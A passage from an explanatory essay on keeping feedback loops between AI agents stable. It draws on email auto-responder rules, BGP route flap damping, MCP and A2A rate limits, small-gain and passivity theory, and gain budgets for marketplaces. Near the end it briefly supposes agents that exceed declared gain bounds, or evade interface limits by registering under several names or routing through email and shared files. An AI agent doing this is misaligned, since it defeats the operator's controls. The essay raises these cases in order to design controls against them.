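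The seven-day rule works even if only one of the two programs follows it. The other program may answer every notice without a label, but it will receive only one notice a week. The drawback is that a person who writes twice in a week about different matters also gets only one notice. Moore also warns that email addresses are easy to forge, so the rules limit the damage from deliberate attacks but do not prevent them.

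AI agents couldn't adopt the labelling rule as it stands. Nearly all messages between agents are automatic, so the agents would stop working together. Moore's standard also covers programs that ask other programs for replies. The program that asks must prevent loops, but the standard doesn't prescribe a method. Agents could more easily adopt the limits on repetition and on the number of recipients.

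### How smoothing can make a loop less stable

Smoothing an overreacting agent's input with a running average can make the loop less stable, because the average lags behind the signal.

If an agent corrects continuously at a rate of b times the error, using information delayed by T, then without smoothing the loop is stable only if b is below π/(2T), or about 1.57/T. At that limit, the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late.

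Now suppose the agent uses an exponential average with time constant T, which gives older readings steadily less weight. For a swing that advances by ω radians per unit of time, the average lags by a further arctan(ωT) and shrinks by a factor of √(1 + ω²T²). The total lag again reaches a quarter of a cycle when

ωT + arctan(ωT) = π/2

which gives ωT ≈ 0.86. The swing neither grows nor fades there if b = ω√(1 + ω²T²), or about 1.13/T. The shrinking helps a little, but the extra lag does more harm, and the limit falls by 28%.

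With a delay of 10 minutes, the limit is 15.7% of the error per minute without smoothing and 11.3% with it. An agent that corrects 13% a minute is therefore stable until an engineer smooths its input. Choosing a different time constant doesn't solve the problem:

| Time constant of the average | Limit on b |
|---|---|
| no smoothing | 1.57/T |
| 0.1 T | 1.44/T |
| T | 1.13/T |
| 10 T | 1.02/T |

However long the average, the limit never falls below 1/T, but it never rises above 1.57/T either.

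Smoothing is still useful against random noise, and it can stabilise an agent that overshoots by jumping straight to a new value. The drafting agent that cut 48 words per comment had a loop gain of −1.2. If it moves only halfway from its last length to its new one each round, the gain becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the alternation almost disappears. The same smoothing lowers the gain of the agent that added 48 words per comment only from 1.2 to 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so its drafts keep growing.

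### Damping unstable internet routes

The internet has a longer record of damping that went wrong. Its routers use a system called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach to neighbouring routers. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) describes how, in the early 1990s, one unreliable line could make a route vanish and return repeatedly, with every major router processing every change. Overloaded routers then fell behind or crashed, which caused further changes.

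Engineers responded in 1993 with route flap damping. A router keeps a penalty score for each route it learns from each neighbour. Under the default settings on Cisco routers, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points, a change of path adds 500, and the score halves every 15 minutes. Above 2,000 points, the router stops using the route until the score falls below 750. Three withdrawals two minutes apart produce a score of about 2,740, which takes 28 minutes to fall below 750. One goal of the method, according to *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), was to avoid slowing recovery for routes that are usually stable.

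*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that damping can delay the recovery of a route that was withdrawn only once. In the paper's main example, five routers all connect to one another, and a sixth router hears about routes from only one of them. One of the five withdraws a route once. The others still store older, longer routes through one another, and they try several of these before finding that none work. As a result, the sixth router receives three changes of path and one withdrawal. These add up to just under 2,500 points, which is enough to make it stop using the route. If the route comes back a moment later, the sixth router ignores it for at least 15 minutes. Under the settings that operators recommended at the time, this could last up to an hour.

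Mao and colleagues reproduced the effect on real Cisco and Juniper routers. The damping mechanism had treated the changes a network normally goes through as it settles as instability. An interface that suspends any agent after four revisions could likewise suspend one that is steadily approaching agreement.

Mao and colleagues tested a remedy that ignores runs of changes in one direction, such as a series of ever-longer paths. It removed the problem in every network they simulated. An interface between AI agents could similarly count reversals instead of changes. It would then avoid damping an agent whose corrections are shrinking smoothly, but it would also miss a runaway loop, which moves in one direction too.

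Damping in one router can also disturb damping in another. Pei, Massey and Zhang found in simulations that damping worked as intended only when a route kept flapping. After a single flap, false suppression of the kind Mao and colleagues described accounted for just 30% of the delay. Routers also stopped and resumed using the route at different times, which changed the updates their neighbours received and therefore the neighbours' scores.

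In 2006, the European operators' group RIPE advised its members to turn off route flap damping. In 2013, it recommended damping again, with a threshold of at least 6,000 points. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of a one-week measurement behind this advice.

| Threshold, in points | Routes suppressed | Reduction in update messages |
|---|---|---|
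| 2,000 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

The 2013 recommendation reports the same reductions but higher shares of suppressed routes, such as 2.1% at 6,000 points. The higher thresholds work reasonably well because about 3% of routes caused 36% of the messages.

Pelsser and colleagues also suggest a test mode in which a router calculates the scores without suppressing anything, so that an operator can see which routes a setting would affect. Operators of agent marketplaces could test a new limit the same way before enforcing it. Pelsser and colleagues also mention that an attacker can fake instability to get somebody else's route suppressed, and marketplace operators would face the same risk.

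### What agent protocols provide

Two widely used standards govern how AI agents connect. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets language models call tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents delegate tasks to one another. The standards include or permit several kinds of damping, but operators have to choose most of the settings.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires every server to limit the rate of tool calls but doesn't specify a rate. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It doesn't describe a hop count. The results of a call may include the time their content last changed, which would let an agent judge how old it is. *Tools* also recommends that programs show tool errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This could work against a quota, because without a waiting time the model may immediately repeat rejected calls.

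According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, each request now carries the tool's name in a header, so a rate limiter can count calls without reading the message. Lists of tools and the contents of resources now come with an expiry time. The same release removed sessions, so any copy of a server can handle any request. Quotas and dwell times therefore need a record that all copies share. If ten copies each allow 50 calls a minute and don't share their counts, an agent can make 500 calls a minute.

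The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification explicitly suggests, but does not require, that a server that repeatedly asks a language model for its next step cap the number of rounds. The July 2026 release deprecates the feature this advice accompanied, though the feature will keep working for at least a year.

For A2A, damping tends to come from whoever builds or hosts the agents. The A2A Project's *Security Guide* for its .NET software makes rate limiting the application author's responsibility. AWS, which hosts A2A agents, returns an error when callers exceed its limits. In the implementation that Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes, messages carry a call depth, and each agent has a limit on it. This hop limit works as long as agents pass the count on. If an agent instead leaves a request in a shared file for another agent to find, the count would restart at zero.

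Finding the loops may be harder than limiting them. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. A2A also doesn't describe what an agent calls inside its own process, according to a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's site. This protects trade secrets, but an operator may see a request go in and an answer come out without knowing that the agent consulted a third agent.

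### A guarantee for agents that nobody controls

An organisation that runs every agent can measure the whole loop and change any part of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contrasts this with shared environments, where several organisations agree on rules, and open ones, where nobody has central authority. As agents move into these settings, each organisation has fewer of the controls. An operator then needs a condition that each participant can meet separately and that guarantees stability for the group.

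Control theorists have such a condition in the small-gain theorem. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, prove a version for any number of connected systems. Let xᵢ be agent i's deviation from equilibrium and u any outside disturbance. The theorem assumes that every agent satisfies a bound of the form

|xᵢ(t)| ≤ βᵢ(|xᵢ(0)|, t) + Σⱼ γᵢⱼ max|xⱼ| + γ max|u|

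The first term is the effect of the agent's starting deviation, which must fade with time. The gain γᵢⱼ is the most that a lasting one-unit deviation in agent j can move agent i. If the spectral radius of the matrix of these gains is below one, the whole network satisfies a bound of the same kind, so its deviations stay limited while outside disturbances continue and die out once the disturbances stop. For two agents, the condition is γ₁₂γ₂₁ < 1.

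Dashkovskiy and colleagues prove that the result also holds for nonlinear responses. The condition, which includes a small safety margin, is then that there is no combination of deviations that the agents' responses could all sustain at once.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it uses only the size of each response and not its sign or timing. Suppose again that two agents each retain half of their deviation each round, and that the first adds 0.6 times the second's deviation while the second subtracts 0.6 times the first's. A lasting deviation of one unit in either agent eventually moves the other by 0.6/(1 − 0.5) = 1.2, so the product of the gains is 1.44 and the theorem doesn't guarantee stability. The loop is nevertheless stable, with a spectral radius of about 0.78. If both agents *add* 0.6 times the other's deviation, the gains have the same sizes but the spectral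 radius is 1.1, so the loop is unstable. A condition based only on sizes can't distinguish these two loops, so it can't guarantee stability for either.

The theorem also requires each agent to settle on its own when nothing disturbs it. A pool of servers whose excess stays until somebody removes it doesn't meet this requirement, so the engineer has to treat the pool and the agents that correct it as one unit. The delay in their reports affects whether this unit meets the requirement and how large its gains are.

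### Gain budgets in a marketplace

The operator of a marketplace can apply the theorem by limiting the sum of each participant's gains. If no participant's gains add up to more than 0.8, the spectral radius can't exceed 0.8. This holds however the participants are connected, so the operator doesn't need to map their connections or know how the agents make decisions.

For sellers, the rule might limit how far a price can be from an agreed reference price. Each seller's price may differ from the reference by at most 0.8 times the largest difference among the prices it responds to, plus $1 so the seller can respond to its own news, such as a change in costs. Once the starting differences have faded, no price can be more than $1/(1 − 0.8) = $5 from the reference. Without the $1 allowance, all prices would converge to the reference and sellers couldn't react to anything new.

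The budget rules out some harmless behaviour. A seller that matches a rival's price has a gain of one, which exceeds the budget, although the seller is only following the market. In the case of the $23 million book, bordeebook's multiplier of 1.27 would exceed the budget, but so would profnath's 0.9983. A marketplace that knew which sellers responded to which could allow higher gains. If two sellers reacted only to each other, it could allow one a gain of 1.2 as long as the other's was at most 0.7, because the product of their gains would be at most 0.84, which is below one.

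A network's membership also changes. Noroozi, Mironchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Small-gain theorem for stability, cooperative control and distributed observation of infinite networks*, study networks that participants can join or leave at any time. They replace a network of unknown size with an infinite one and prove that the infinite network is stable if the spectral radius of its gains is below one and every participant recovers at or above some common minimum speed. They call an older condition, which requires each individual gain to be below one, "very conservative". They leave open how closely the infinite network matches a real one of changing size.

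A limit on loop gain would restrict the agents less if it applied only when something was about to go wrong. Wang, Liu and Jiang (2026), in *Input-to-State Safety and Small-Gain Theorems for Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, prove a result of this kind for safety, meaning that a system stays out of forbidden states. A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe, so the theorem limits the gains around every loop, but only near the boundary of the safe region. They apply it to moving robots that push away from one another only when they get too close. In a marketplace, sellers could match prices freely within a normal range but would have to respond more weakly near its edge. Prices might still oscillate within the range, since safety in this sense doesn't require them to settle.

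### Passivity

Passivity is a different kind of condition that uses the sign of the feedback. A passive component can't put more energy into a loop than it has received, just as a spring returns at most the energy used to compress it. If two passive components are connected in negative feedback, neither can supply the energy for growing oscillations, however strongly they respond.

Suppose two agents act continuously. Each one's deviation fades at a rate of 0.5, the first adds k times the second's deviation and the second subtracts k times the first's:

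dx₁/dt = −0.5x₁ + k x₂

dx₂/dt = −0.5x₂ − k x₁

If the stored energy is defined as (x₁² + x₂²)/2, its rate of change is −0.5(x₁² + x₂²), because the two terms that contain k cancel. The energy always falls, so the pair is stable even with k = 100. The small-gain theorem would guarantee stability only for k below 0.5.

Delay can remove this protection. If the two agents instead act in rounds, each keeping half its deviation and responding to the other's last output, the spectral radius is √(0.25 + k²), and the pair is stable only when k is below about 0.87. Language-model agents nearly always act in rounds and with some delay. It is also unclear what corresponds to energy in an exchange of text, so passivity is more promising for agents that exchange quantities, such as power or server capacity.

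### Agents that change after they declare a bound

A gain budget works only if participants stay within it, and an agent that learns may not. An agent's gain might be 0.7 when its developer declares it, then rise to 1.1 as the agent learns that reacting more sharply to rivals wins more sales, without anyone changing its code. A language model's response also depends on its context, so it can change even if the model isn't learning. Liu and colleagues also measured only average slopes, whereas the theorem requires an upper limit that holds for every input.

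The operator can instead enforce the budget at the interface by trimming any output that exceeds the participant's limit. In a marketplace where agents respond only to the previous round, a limit of 0.8 shrinks the largest deviation by at least 20% every round, apart from the effects of new disturbances. This holds even if the agents change their policies every round, which a spectral radius below one wouldn't guarantee. Agents also can't get around a hard limit by requesting larger changes, as they could if the operator passed on a fixed fraction of each change.

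Trimming requires the interface to identify which changes an agent is reacting to, and agents can evade it. Where a shared resource adds up its users' requests, the operator has to divide the budget among the users, so someone who registers one agent under five names gets five shares. An agent can also affect others through email, a shared file or a second marketplace, which adds gain that the interface doesn't measure.
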